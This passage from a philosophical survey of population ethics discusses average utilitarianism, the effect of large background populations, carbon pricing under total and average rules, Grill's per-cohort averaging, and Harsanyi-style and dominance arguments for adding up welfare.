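| People counted besides the newcomers | Average with 100,000 at 5 | Average with 1,000 at 50 |
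|---|---|---|
| 10,000 living people | 4.64 | 5.45 |
| 10,000 living and a million past people | 1.36 | 1.05 |

If we had not known about the million past people, discovering records of their lives would reverse our choice. McMahan concludes that both restrictions are arbitrary, and that only an average over everyone who ever lives avoids this objection.

A more principled restriction depends on what an agent can affect. One commenter on the LessWrong post proposed averaging only over the agent's future light cone, which is the region of space and time that she could reach from here and now without travelling faster than light. She can't affect anything outside this region, so the average excludes the ancient Egyptians and any aliens out of reach. The commenter noted that it would then probably be bad to have a child who was worse off than the average person alive today. The proposal still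 counts against having many children who would be happy, but it at least compares them with people nearby.

Another commenter objected that agents at different places and times have different light cones, so they get different averages for the same outcome. The commenter thought utilitarianism's one good feature was that anyone with complete information would arrive at the same figure, and that the restriction gives this up. A defender of the restriction replied that nobody can have complete information about the universe, so it makes no sense to judge actions by a standard that requires it.

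Tarsney and Thomas show that the disagreement can do harm even when everyone has perfect information. In their example, two agents each maximise average welfare in their own future. Ann acts first and creates either one person at welfare 0, who dies before Ben acts, or one person at −1, who lives later. Ben then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

| Ann creates | Ben creates | Ann's average | Ben's average |
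|---|---|---|---|
| One person at 0 | Three people at 5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| One person at 0 | One person at 6 | 3 | 6 |
| One person at −1 | Three people at 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| One person at −1 | One person at 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If Ann creates the person at 0, that life is over when Ben chooses, so he creates one person at 6. If she creates the person at −1, that person still counts in Ben's average, so he creates three people at 5 to dilute the effect. Ann foresees this and creates the person at −1, because her average is then 3.5 rather than 3. Yet both would prefer a different outcome, the person at 0 followed by the three people at 5. A binding promise from Ben would solve the problem, but agents in different eras cannot always make such promises. Tarsney and Thomas credit the argument to a 1989 paper by Rabinowicz.

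Tarsney and Thomas also object that the restriction abandons the idea that we have reason to make the world better. Defenders of the restriction would have to explain why raising the average in one's own light cone is a reason to do something that makes the world as a whole worse. Leaving out the past also revives the killing objection, as it does for Hurka's future-only averages.

### When the background population is large

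Under average utilitarianism, the people whom a choice cannot affect influence more than close decisions. Tarsney and Thomas prove that when this background population is large enough and has average welfare c, average utilitarianism ranks options the same way as critical-level utilitarianism with critical level c.

To state their theorem exactly, let Z be the background population, and let X and Y be the populations that could exist alongside it. Write |X| for the number of people in X, and V(X) for its critical-level value, the sum of each person's welfare minus c. If V(X) is greater than V(Y), then X + Z has a higher average than Y + Z whenever

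|Z| > (|X|V(Y) − |Y|V(X)) / (V(X) − V(Y)).

To prove this, we measure everyone's welfare from c, so the background population's total welfare is zero. The average of X + Z then exceeds c by V(X)/(|X| + |Z|), and the average of Y + Z exceeds c by V(Y)/(|Y| + |Z|). When Z is very large, the two denominators are almost equal, so the option with the larger V has the higher average. To find the threshold, we require the first fraction to be larger than the second and solve for |Z|.

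Suppose ten people could have welfare 2 each, or 1 each alongside a hundred new people at 1.5. The totals are 20 and 160. If the background people have welfare 0 (c = 0), the threshold is (110 × 20 − 10 × 160)/(160 − 20), or about 4.29, so five of them are enough to reverse the order of the averages.

| Background people at 0 | Average with ten at 2 | Average with ten at 1 and a hundred at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
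| None | 2 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 1.43 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.144 |

McMahan's example works the same way. With c equal to 1, the threshold is about 12,821 background people, more than the 10,000 living people but fewer than the 1,010,000 living and dead combined.

The result follows from how much one added life changes the average. Adding a person at welfare w to N people with average welfare L changes the average by (w − L)/(N + 1). In a small population, each newcomer changes L and N enough to alter the next one's effect. When a hundred people at 1.5 join ten people at 1, the first raises the average by about 0.045 and the hundredth by about 0.0004. If a million people at 0 also exist, L stays close to 0 and N close to a million, so the first and the hundredth each raise the average by about 1.5 millionths. Whoever else joins, each newcomer then contributes roughly (w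 − c)/N, where c is the average welfare of the large existing population. These contributions add up to critical-level value divided by N.

The background people's average welfare matters as well as their number. If they are at 1 instead of 0, the threshold in the example rises from 4.29 to 15. If their average is above 1.4, the ten people at 2 still rank higher however many background people there are.

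Variable-value theories also converge with critical-level utilitarianism when the background population is large enough, although no general formula gives the size required. Many egalitarian theories converge with prioritarian ones. For example, if a theory subtracts a penalty for the average gap between people's welfare levels, adding a person to a huge population changes the penalty by an amount that depends almost entirely on how far her welfare is from the levels already there. Her contribution is then a function of her own welfare, as in a prioritarian sum.

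The theorem implies that, if the world contains enough other people, the average view favours the couple having the child whenever her welfare would be above c. This makes averagism much more like an additive theory, but it does not answer the objection about the Egyptians, because the critical level now depends almost entirely on people the couple cannot affect.

### The size of the real background

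Fewer than 10¹⁰ humans are alive today, and about 10¹¹ have ever lived. Tarsney and Thomas argue that other animals make the background population far larger. They take 10¹¹ as a low estimate of the number of wild mammals alive at any time, and assume that a tenth die each year. Over the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, that gives at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives at least 5 × 10²⁰.

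These numbers are much larger than the present human population, but the number of future lives could be as large or larger. If Earth kept its present population for another billion years, there would be about 10¹⁷ more lives, and Bostrom estimates that a civilisation of digital minds spread through space could contain 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each. Tarsney and Thomas note that the universe appears to be at least a hundred times larger than the part we could ever reach. If life arises independently in many places, at least 99 per cent of it should therefore be background for us. They are much less confident in this argument than in the count of past animals.

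They regard any claim about the background's average welfare as speculative. If the background consists mainly of small animals that die young, the average is probably close to zero and perhaps slightly negative. If it consists mainly of advanced alien civilisations, the average could be anything. In the first case, having almost any child with a life worth living would be good under average utilitarianism, as it is under total utilitarianism.

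Even if a mouse counts for less than a person in the average, the weighted number of past mammals far exceeds the present human population. Kagan suggests a weight of one fiftieth, which reduces the count of past mammals to about 10¹⁶. Weighting by lifespan and by the number of neurons in the cortex, of which people have about 2,875 times as many as mice, reduces it to about 10¹³, still a thousand times the present human population. Weighting by lifespan is natural on the slice average, since a short life contains fewer time-slices. Even if only human beings count, past people outnumber the living by about ten to one.

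Restricting the average to the future light cone would exclude past animals but still leave a large background. Most choices hardly change how many wild animals will live at each welfare level over the next century, even if they change which animals are born. On the conservative estimates above, those animals include 10¹² mammals and 10¹⁴ vertebrates. Most people alive now are also background for most decisions, including how to spend a million dollars on malaria nets.

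How closely the views converge depends on the choice. Tarsney and Thomas consider how much welfare the present generation should give up to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that would prevent a large future population from existing. They assume 10¹⁰ present people at welfare 1, 10¹⁷ future people at 2, a background population at 0 and a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. They rank risky options by expected value. The table converts their results into the sacrifice per person that would be worth making to cut the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion.

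| Rule | Background population | Sacrifice per person |
|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 0.000000002 |
| Average | 10¹³ | 0.000004 |
| Average | 10²⁰ | 0.02 |
| Critical level of 0, or total | Any | 0.02 |

With the smallest estimate of the background, avoiding the catastrophe matters two thousand times as much to an averagist as it would with no background, but only one five-thousandth as much as it does to a total utilitarian. Convergence is therefore well supported for choices such as the couple's, but much less certain for choices about the whole future of humanity.

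### Bad additions and manipulation

Because the average view converges with critical-level views, it shares their drawbacks. When the average welfare of the background population is close to zero, the average view can favour adding a huge number of lives barely worth living over adding excellent ones, as Budolfson and Spears also found. When the background lives are very good, it leads to a form of the sadistic conclusion, in which, for any number of terrible lives, adding enough merely good lives instead can count as worse. Tarsney and Thomas point out that an additive theory with a single critical level has at most one of these faults, whereas the average view has both, depending on who else exists.

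Other agents could exploit this dependence. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way is an average utilitarian and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy is a total utilitarian. The galaxies can exchange messages but cannot otherwise interact. The Andromedans create an astronomical number of small, short-lived animals with welfare very close to zero, and send proof to the Milky Way. The average welfare of the background population is now near zero, so the average utilitarians must choose as total utilitarians would. Similarly, anyone able to create enough extremely happy beings could make average utilitarians oppose the birth of people with merely good lives.

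The averagists' view gives the Andromedans a reason to create these animals, and creating them makes the world worse by averagist standards if average welfare was positive before. A separable theory cannot be exploited this way. Tarsney and Thomas do not consider this vulnerability a weighty reason to reject averaging, because nearly every agent, including total utilitarians, can be exploited in some way.

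### Carbon prices under the two rules

Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2017) measured how much the choice of rule can matter for climate policy in *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*. They used DICE, an economic model that balances the cost of cutting emissions now against the damage from warming later. For each population projection, they calculated the best carbon price under a total rule and under an average rule. The total rule multiplies average wellbeing in each period by the number of people alive and adds up the discounted results. The average rule adds up the discounted averages without multiplying by population.

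Replacing the United Nations' low population projection with its high one raises the best carbon price for 2025 by 85 per cent under the total rule, but by only 5 per cent under the average rule. Under the total rule, the increase for 2050 is 120 per cent, and the world should stop emitting carbon more than half a century earlier with the high projection. Both rules allow less warming when the population is larger, but the effect is stronger under the total rule.

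A larger population affects the carbon price in two ways. More people produce more emissions, which matters under both rules, but mainly in the long run. More people also suffer from any given amount of warming, which matters only under the total rule. Suppose that cutting emissions lowers each person's wellbeing today by 1.5 units and raises each person's wellbeing in a later period by 1 unit. If the later population is twice as large and there is no discounting, the cut is better under the total rule, because 2 units are gained for every 1.5 lost. It is worse under the average rule, because the sum of averages falls by 0.5. Scovronick and colleagues find that switching between the two projections under the total rule matters about as much as changing the annual discount rate on future wellbeing from 0.1 to 1.5 per cent, a choice economists have debated at length.

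The gap between these figures arises because the average rule takes a separate average for each period and then adds the periods. It does not measure how far the total and the life average disagree. In each run of the model, the population is the same whatever the carbon price, so dividing total wellbeing by the number of lives cannot change which price is best. Scovronick and colleagues mention another version of the average rule that divides the discounted total by the discounted number of people. For the same reason, this version would give the same best price as the total rule.

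The total and the life average can disagree about policies that change the size of the population. Scovronick and colleagues estimate that if population followed the low projection instead of the middle one, cutting emissions would cost billions of dollars a year less in the near term under the total rule, while the savings under their average rule would come much later. These savings exceed the shortfall in spending on development policies that may lower fertility. On the total view, though, a smaller population is better overall only if the savings outweigh the lost wellbeing of the people who would not exist.

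Broome worries that we cannot work out what to do about climate change until we know how to value changes in population. Arrhenius and colleagues reply that rival theories may, given the facts, favour the same policy. They add that the impossibility theorems rely on populations of unlimited size, and that an incomplete ranking can satisfy suitably limited versions of all the theorems' conditions over the populations that policy could actually produce. The DICE results partly support their first reply. Total and average utilitarianism both favour a higher carbon price when the population is larger, but they differ greatly over how much higher it should be in the next few decades.

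### Infinite populations

All these comparisons assume that the number of people is finite. Wilkinson points out in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* that current physics predicts an infinite universe containing infinitely many happy and unhappy lives. The positive welfare then adds up to infinity and the negative welfare to minus infinity, so the total is undefined whether or not the couple has a child.

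The average does no better, because the change made by one new life shrinks to zero as N grows without limit. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that averagists could still compare worlds with finite differences by using a critical level equal to the background's average. But an infinite background may not have an average. For example, people might be spaced evenly along a line, with welfare 10 up to a distance of 10 from some starting point, 0 from there to 100, 10 from there to 1,000, and so on. If we count outwards, the running average swings between about 1 and 9 forever. A child with welfare 5 would raise the average of some regions and lower that of others.

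Wilkinson's approach compares running totals instead. We add up the value within some distance of a point in space and time in each of two worlds, then let the distance grow. If one world's total eventually becomes larger and stays larger, whichever point we start from, that world is better. When the couple's child is the only difference, every large enough region contains 60 more units of welfare in the world with her, so having her is better. The approach also works with a critical level. The value assigned to an empty position cancels out except where the child would be, so a critical level of 5 reduces her contribution to 55.

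Relativity causes trouble for this method, because observers moving at different speeds disagree about distances in space and time. Wilkinson imagines a planet, Erid, whose civilisation will last forever, with happy lives beginning at regular intervals. A visit from a spacecraft would set the planet drifting slightly without affecting anyone's welfare. For an observer at rest relative to the undisturbed planet, lives on the drifting planet are farther from the starting point and enter the sum later, so the drift seems to make the world worse. But it seems to make the world better to an observer moving with the drifting planet.

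To avoid this, Wilkinson measures separation by the spacetime interval, which combines distance and time into a quantity on which all observers agree in flat spacetime. Regions defined this way can extend without limit and contain infinitely many lives. But if the starting point lies in the agent's past, she can affect only a finite part of each region, and the options differ only in that part. One world then counts as better if its sum stays ahead from at least one starting point that gives finite sums, and the other world's sum stays ahead from none. On this rule, the two futures of Erid are equally good. Wilkinson thinks the method probably also works in most realistic curved spacetimes, with a suitable measure of separation. The simple version can produce intransitive rankings, but he says a further modification would prevent this.

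## Averaging within generations and adding across them

The ancient Egyptians affect the value of a child born today only because the life average pools everyone who ever lives. Grill proposes averaging lifetime welfare separately within each generation, or birth cohort, and then adding up the averages. If a₁ is the average lifetime welfare of people born in the first period, a₂ that of people born in the second, and so on, the value of the whole population is

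V = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ.

A period could be a year, and a period without births adds zero.

A new child changes only her own generation's average, so the formula for one added life now applies within that generation. If a child with welfare 60 joins nine others whose average is 50, she raises the sum of the generations' averages by (60 − 50)/10 = 1. The welfare of the ancient Egyptians doesn't affect this result.

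The proposal also gives value to humanity's survival. If two generations each average 100 and a third averages 90, the third raises the sum from 200 to 290, whereas it would lower the life average. Any generation with a positive average makes the world better on this view, whatever its size. Grill thinks this fits what people hope for. We hope that people born in 2100 will have good lives and that humanity will last, but we don't hope that many people will be born in 2100.

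In the extreme case, this view implies that a world with a single happy person who clones herself on her deathbed, generation after generation, could be better than one with billions of people who are slightly less happy. Grill replies that such a world may seem poor because it lacks culture and diversity, which have value apart from anyone's welfare. For those who still find it poor, he suggests adding a separate value for having enough births in each period, for instance up to the first million good lives.

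Tarsney and colleagues know of nobody before Grill who explicitly defended this view as the correct theory, but economists often add up averages for each period, partly out of convenience and tradition. The average rule in the climate study by Scovronick and colleagues did this. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper about the risk of extinction, uses a parameter that runs from 0, where only average welfare in each period counts, to 1, where total welfare counts. In a growing population, any value below 1 raises the discount rate on the future, because each person in a larger generation has less weight. At 0, if each generation is twice as large as the one before, each of its members has half as much weight as a member of the previous generation.

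### Adding or averaging at each step

Grill's rule averages welfare over people and then adds the averages over times. Either step could be a sum or an average, which makes four simple combinations. *Timeline Utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists all four. Within each history below, everyone has the same lifetime welfare, and each rule ranks a different history highest.

| History | Add people, add times | Add people, average times | Average people, add times | Average people, average times |
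|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three generations of ten people at 2 | **60** | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| One generation of ten people at 4 | 40 | **40** | 4 | 4 |
| Three generations of one person at 5 | 15 | 5 | **15** | 5 |
| One generation of one person at 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | **8** |

Under the two rules that average over times, adding another good generation can make a history worse. If the person at 8 in the last history were followed by a second person at 7, the history's value under both rules would fall from 8 to 7.5.

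The table omits the life average, so the post is not quite right that the usual debate about total and average utilitarianism compares the first and third columns. The life average matches the fourth column when generations are the same size, but otherwise it gives larger generations more weight. If ten people at 2 are followed by one person at 8, the life average is about 2.5, while the average of the two generations' averages is 5.

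The post also applies its rules to moments instead of generations, averaging over the people alive at each moment. Greaves (2017), in *Climate change and optimum population*, calls the sum of these averages "instantaneous averagism" and rejects it. The killing objection applies again, and the sum can change even when nobody's lifetime welfare changes. Suppose Joe loses 6 units in his youth, when two people are alive, and gains 6 in middle age, when three are alive. The sum changes by −3 + 2 = −1, although his life is as good as before and nobody else is affected.

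### Which period a life belongs to

Grill averages lifetime welfare partly to avoid the killing objection. But he then has to assign each life to a period, and most ways of doing so bring the objection back.

Counting a life in every year it lasts gives longer lives more influence. In Grill's example, one person lives for 80 years and has lifetime welfare 90. Another could live for 80 years with lifetime welfare 50, or die at 70 with 48. The yearly averages add up to 5,600 if the second person lives to 80, but to 5,730 if she dies at 70, because the last ten years then contain only the better life. Counting each life only in the year of death can also give a higher sum when someone dies earlier and has a worse life. Suppose one person with lifetime welfare 10 dies in year 1 and another with 90 dies in year 2. If a third person dies in year 2 with 90, the sum is 10 + 90 = 100. If she dies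 in year 1 with 80, the sum is 45 + 90 = 135.

Grill therefore assigns each life to the year it begins. Later events cannot change that year, so an early death affects the sum only through the person's lifetime welfare.

The sum still depends on when people are born. If two people with welfare 90 are born in year 1 and one with welfare 10 is born in year 2, the sum of the averages is 90 + 10 = 100. If one of the two at 90 is born in year 2 instead, the average for year 2 rises to 50 and the sum is 90 + 50 = 140. Parfit thought it absurd that an outcome could be better merely because of when people live. Grill replies that it seems better for all generations to do well than for some to do well and others badly, even if the same lives are lived in both cases, since an epoch in which every life went badly would be tragic.

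Years without births cause a further problem. If a hundred people are born in year 1 and another hundred in year 3, all with welfare 100, the yearly averages add up to 200. Delaying one birth from the end of year 1 to the start of year 2 raises the total to 300, because year 2 now has an average too. To smooth out such jumps, Grill suggests giving each year the average welfare of everyone born from fifteen years before it to fifteen years after.

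Adding over time also leads to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, as Hurka pointed out. With yearly averages, five million years at an average of 1,000 are worth the same as five billion years at an average of 1. Grill is willing to accept this, and expects it to trouble people less than the original conclusion if they care more about how long humanity lasts than about how many people there are. Someone who cannot accept it could give high averages extra weight, for example by squaring each average before adding. It would then take five trillion years at 1 to match the five million at 1,000, which is far longer than the sun will last. But if time had no limit, a long enough history at an average of 1 would still be worth more.

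### Unrelated contemporaries

Tarsney and colleagues argue that the proposal avoids only the most literal version of the objection about the Egyptians. The ancient Egyptians' contemporaries in Mesoamerica had no contact with them, yet belonged to the same birth cohorts. Suppose a Mesoamerican couple could have a child with a welfare level of 60. If her cohort contains only ten other people, all Mesoamericans at level 50, she raises its average. If it also contains ninety Egyptians at level 80, the average without her is 77, and she lowers it.

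The same goes for other species, if their welfare counts, and for aliens in distant galaxies. Tarsney and colleagues ask whether parents should avoid conceiving in a year when periodical cicadas hatch, so that their child belongs to a smaller cohort and has more effect on that cohort's average welfare. For aliens far enough away, relativity also makes it unclear which births belong to the same year.

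Morally important connections between people's lives do not divide people into separate groups within which welfare could be averaged. Suppose a merchant trades with a farmer, and the farmer trades with a weaver whom the merchant never deals with. Any grouping that keeps trading partners together must also put the merchant and the weaver together. A long enough chain of such connections could link people today with the ancient Egyptians.

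Grill accepts that contemporaries affect the value of a new life and finds this tolerable for future people. The proposal answers the original objection if the problem was that the Egyptians lived long ago, but not if it was that their lives have nothing to do with the child's, because the lives of unreachable contemporaries are equally unrelated to it.

### A change that makes everyone worse off

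The reply's other main objection applies to neither total nor average utilitarianism. Suppose one cohort contains two people, with lifetime welfare of 10 and 4, and the next contains one person, with lifetime welfare of 1. The person at 4 could instead be born in the later cohort with the same lifetime welfare.

| | Earlier cohort | Later cohort | Sum of averages | Total | Life average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
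| Original births | 10 and 4 | 1 | 7 + 1 = 8 | 15 | 5 |
| One birth moved | 10 | 4 and 1 | 10 + 2.5 = 12.5 | 15 | 5 |
| One birth moved, and everyone loses 0.5 | 9.5 | 3.5 and 0.5 | 9.5 + 2 = 11.5 | 13.5 | 4.5 |

Moving the birth raises the sum by more than half, although nobody is better off. The sum remains well above 8 even if the move also lowers everyone's welfare by 0.5, so on this view a change that harms every person can be an improvement.

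The example in Tarsney and colleagues has the same structure. Two people with welfare 21 and 31 are born in the first period and one with welfare 11 in the second, so the averages sum to 26 + 11 = 37. If the person at 21 is born in the second period instead and everyone loses 1 unit, the averages are 30 and 15, and the sum rises to 45. Statisticians call this the Okie paradox, after Will Rogers's joke that when the Okies left Oklahoma for California, they raised the average intelligence of both states. Broome made a similar objection in 1992, and Toby Ord made one in an unpublished paper.

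Moving a person from one cohort to another raises both averages whenever her welfare is below the average of the cohort she leaves and above the average of the cohort she joins. The problem is therefore hard to fix by changing how the averages are combined. Discounting later cohorts or giving extra weight to high averages would still favour the move, because both averages rise.

Longer averaging periods do not help either. If the two cohorts are forty years apart, no 31-year average includes both. Each cohort's average then counts in 31 different years, so the sums are 248 before the move and 387.5 after it. Such a delay is possible in principle, since Grill himself considers embryos frozen for later development.

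This happens because a person's weight depends on the size of her cohort. In the original outcome, the people at 10 and 4 share a cohort, so each has weight ½, and the person at 1 has weight 1. The move doubles the weight of the best-off person to 1, halves that of the worst-off person to ½, and leaves the person at 4 with weight ½. Moving a birth does not change anyone's weight in the total or the life average.

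Grill noticed that these weights, if applied to people who already exist, would give us more reason to help someone born in a year with few births than someone born in a year with many. He finds this implausible, and it is one of his reasons for averaging only over future good lives. But this restriction does not answer the objection, since all three people in the example could be future people with good lives.

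A defender might reply that nobody could have been born in a different generation, so the later person at 4 would be someone else. Grill cannot easily say this, because his own example about birth dates moves the same person from one year to another. The reply would not help much anyway, because the later outcome would still contain as many people as the original one, with lower welfare at every rank, and the view would still imply that it is better. As Greaves points out, any theory that treats when people live as important in itself will sometimes rank one outcome above another even though both contain the same number of people with the same levels of lifetime welfare.

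Grill's remark about tragic epochs does not explain the verdict either. Moving the birth widens the gap between the two cohorts' averages from 6 to 7.5. The later cohort's average rises only because someone better off has joined it, and the person at welfare level 1 does not benefit.

Grill does not appear to have answered the reply in print. His Umeå University staff page, *Kalle Grill*, lists publications up to 2025, but none in *Utilitas*, which published the exchange, after the original article. That article suggests, as a possible defence, that future lives matter only collectively, so a generation can do better even if none of its members does. Tarsney and colleagues reject this idea. They allow that a club or a corporation might have interests of its own, but deny that the collection of everyone born in a certain year does.

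They also doubt that averaging captures the intuition behind the defence, which is that one more unexceptional future life adds no value. On Grill's view, such a life makes the world better if its welfare is even slightly above its cohort's average, and worse if it is slightly below. Critical-range utilitarianism fits the intuition better, because its neutral range does not depend on who else is born that year.

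## Choosing when the size of the population is uncertain

The cases so far have mostly counted against averaging. The main argument in its favour comes from Harsanyi, who asked what a self-interested person would choose from behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing whose life she would live. If she is equally likely to be any of the N people in an outcome, her expected welfare is the total divided by N, which is the life average. In the earlier example, a world with A and B gives her an equal chance of 24 or 1, so her expected welfare is 12.5. A world that also contains C gives her equal chances of 24, 1 or 7, which lowers her expected welfare to 10.67, so she would choose the world without C.

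The argument requires a scale of welfare on which a gamble is worth exactly its expected welfare, since a cautious person might prefer a guaranteed 12 to an even chance of 24 or 1. The chooser must also compare being one person with being another, when the two may want different things from life. *Fair Utilitarianism* points out that Harsanyi assumed everyone behind the veil would make these comparisons in the same way, which critics have disputed. But these doubts apply equally to adding welfare across people and to averaging it.

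Another reply applies only to the average. The chooser is sure to exist, yet she might turn out to be C, who exists in only one of the two worlds. Suppose instead that she is equally likely to be any of K possible people and that she values not existing at v. If N people exist with total welfare T, her expected value is (T + (K − N)v)/K. This is the window sum with a default of v, divided by the constant K, so she ranks outcomes by critical-level value with c = v, or by the total if v is zero.

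| | A and B | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Sure to exist | 12.5 | 10.67 |
| May be any of the three, non-existence worth 0 | 8.33 | 10.67 |
| May be any of the three, non-existence worth 10 | 11.67 | 10.67 |

An averagist can object that v has no correct value, because someone who never exists has no level of welfare. That may be right, but it does not restore the original argument. Without v, the chooser cannot compare worlds in which she might not exist, so the veil only helps her choose between populations of the same size, which the average and the total rank the same way. The averagist could instead use the veil to be impartial among whoever exists in each world. But dividing by the number of people in that world is then an assumption about what matters that the veil no longer supports.

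### A gamble that affects only Bob

Harsanyi's other famous argument, his aggregation theorem, leads to adding up welfare. As *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains, it relies on the ex-ante Pareto principle, under which a prospect (an option with uncertain results) that is at least as good as another for everyone is also morally at least as good. For a fixed population, the two arguments support the same ranking. But when some people might not exist, averaging conflicts with the idea behind the Pareto principle.

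*Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected* (Gustafsson and Spears 2023) shows this with two equally likely states of the world. Bob exists in both states. Ann exists only in state 1, with welfare 1 whichever option we choose.

| | Option F, state 1 | Option F, state 2 | Option G, state 1 | Option G, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | does not exist | 1 | does not exist |
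| Bob | 1 | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 7 | 10 | 1 |

The expected average is 4 under F and 3 under G, while the expected total is 4.5 under F and 5.5 under G. The choice makes no difference to Ann. Bob has an even chance of welfare 1 or 7 under F, and an even chance of 1 or 9 under G, so G is better for him however cautious he is. Maximising the expected average therefore means choosing F, which is worse for the only person affected. F would still have the higher expected average if G also raised Ann's welfare from 1 to 2.

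The reason is that Bob's good result under G comes in the state he shares with Ann, where each unit of his welfare adds only half a unit to the average. Behind Harsanyi's veil, the chooser would have a one-half chance of Bob's 7 under F but only a one-quarter chance of his 9 under G, because in state 1 she might be Ann, a risk Bob himself does not face.

Gustafsson and Spears point out that averagists' answers to older objections do not work here. Averagists can avoid the sadistic conclusion by denying that any life has negative welfare, but everyone in this example has positive welfare. They can also insist that it matters how happy the ancient Egyptians were, but Ann's situation is the same under both options.

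An egalitarian might still prefer F, because G leaves Bob far better off than Ann in state 1. But F's higher expected average does not depend on that inequality. If Ann had welfare 9 in state 1, G would make her and Bob equal and F would not, yet F would still have the higher expected average, 6 against 5.

Averagists could avoid the example by averaging in a different order. Ex-ante average utilitarianism first works out each possible person's expected welfare given that she exists, then averages these figures. It correctly favours G, by 3 to 2.5. However, it can favour an option that has the lower average in every state. Suppose there are two equally likely states. Under the first option, Ann and Bob both have 5 in state 1, and Bob lives alone at 1 in state 2. Under the second, Ann lives alone at 6 in state 1, and both have 2 in state 2. The second option has the higher average in both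 states, 6 against 5 and 2 against 1. But Ann's expected welfare is 5 under the first option and 4 under the second, and Bob's is 3 and 2, so the ex-ante average favours the first by 4 to 3. Harsanyi's published papers of 1985 and 1986 use the expected average, although he seems to defend the ex-ante version in correspondence with Ng.

### Deriving expected total welfare from dominance

*Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, 2023) builds a theorem on the example of Ann and Bob. The paper is a later version of *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*. The theorem uses six conditions. Three of them, completeness, anonymity and continuity, also appeared in the theorem that leads from separability to a sum, and again apply only to outcomes without risk. The other three are new.

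- Egalitarian critical level: there is some level c such that, if everyone in a population is at c, adding another person at c leaves it equally good.
- Statewise dominance: if one prospect has at least as good an outcome as another in every state, it is at least as good, and if its outcome is also better in some state, it is better.
- Correlated dominance: suppose that two prospects have the same people in each state, and that anyone who exists in only some states has one fixed level of welfare in both prospects. If we can rearrange the states of one prospect so that everyone who is sure to exist does at least as well in every state as under the other, and someone does better in some state, then that prospect is better.

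A ranking satisfies all six conditions if and only if it compares prospects by the expected value of the sum of f(w) − f(c) over people. This formula defines the critical-level generalized utilitarian family, which includes total utilitarianism, prioritarian rankings and rankings with nonzero critical levels. The theorem therefore supports adding over people and states, but not total utilitarianism in particular.

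The average satisfies the other four conditions, but an averagist has to give up one of the two dominance conditions, even if she does not rank prospects by expected value. By the average, Ann at 1 and Bob at 9 are as good as Bob alone at 5, and Ann and Bob both at 1 are as good as Bob alone at 1. Statewise dominance lets us substitute these outcomes, so option F is as good as Bob alone with an even chance of 1 or 7, and option G is as good as Bob alone with an even chance of 5 or 1. Correlated dominance then makes F better. But when applied directly to the original options, it makes G better.

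The proof leads to expected values because its conditions let us move people's welfare from one state to another. Suppose state 1 contains one person at 6 and state 2 contains two other people at 3 and 4. We can add the second pair to state 1 at the critical level c without making it better or worse. The pair now exist in both states, so correlated dominance lets us swap their welfare between the states. State 1 then has people at 6, 3 and 4, while state 2 has only two people at c, who add nothing. This prospect is as good as the original, so the original's value depends on a single sum over everyone in both states.

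Critics have reasons to reject several of the conditions. Those who think populations of different sizes cannot always be compared will reject completeness. Gustafsson and colleagues reply that incomplete rankings usually face arguments about inconsistent choices over time. They also reply that, on such a view, stopping severe warming might not be preferable to allowing it, because different people would exist. This second reply seems too strong against critical-range utilitarianism, which compares populations of equal size whoever belongs to them. Giving up completeness also doesn't obviously help average utilitarianism. Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, use a version of expected utility theory that allows incomplete preferences. Combined with a condition like ex-ante Pareto and some basic axioms,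 this theory leads to a ranking that still adds up welfare, but with a set of critical levels instead of one.

Statewise dominance is open to question. If Ann and Bob both need a medicine and there is only one dose, tossing a coin for it produces the same kind of outcome in each state as giving it to Ann. Statewise dominance and anonymity together then imply that the toss is no better than giving Ann the dose, and someone who values fair chances may disagree. The theorem also assumes finite populations. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, explore a conflict between statewise dominance and a Pareto principle when there may be infinitely many people, and show that it affects many theories besides utilitarianism.

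Egalitarians are the most likely to reject correlated dominance, although Gustafsson and colleagues designed it to avoid a standard egalitarian objection. In an example from Roger Myerson, the first option gives Ann and Bob 1 each in one state and 0 each in the other. The second gives one of them 1 and the other 0 in each state, with the roles reversed between states. Each person faces the same gamble under both options, but only the first guarantees equality. A stronger dominance condition, which considers each person's prospects separately, would make the two options equally good. Correlated dominance permits a preference for equality because no single rearrangement of the states turns one option into the other for both people. But the six conditions together still make the options equally good, so the egalitarian has to reject at least one condition.

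### The small chance of being alone

Ranking options by expected average welfare gives a unit of welfare less weight in states with more people. Tarsney (2021) applies this to solipsism, the hypothesis that only one person exists and imagines everyone else. If solipsism is true, a benefit to that person raises average welfare by its full amount, so even someone who is almost certain that other people exist may have to act as if they did not.

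Suppose an averagist has a credence, or degree of belief, of one in a billion that she is the only being with welfare, and thinks that otherwise there are a trillion.

| | Gain in the average if others exist | Gain if she is alone | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit for herself | 10⁻¹² | 1 | about 1.001 × 10⁻⁹ |
| One unit for someone else | 10⁻¹² | 0 | about 10⁻¹² |

On the average view, a benefit to her counts about as much as a benefit a thousand times larger to someone else. In general, when her credence in solipsism is p and there would otherwise be N beings, her own welfare counts about 1 + pN times as much as anyone else's. On the total view, a unit of welfare for someone else counts only a billionth less than a unit for her.

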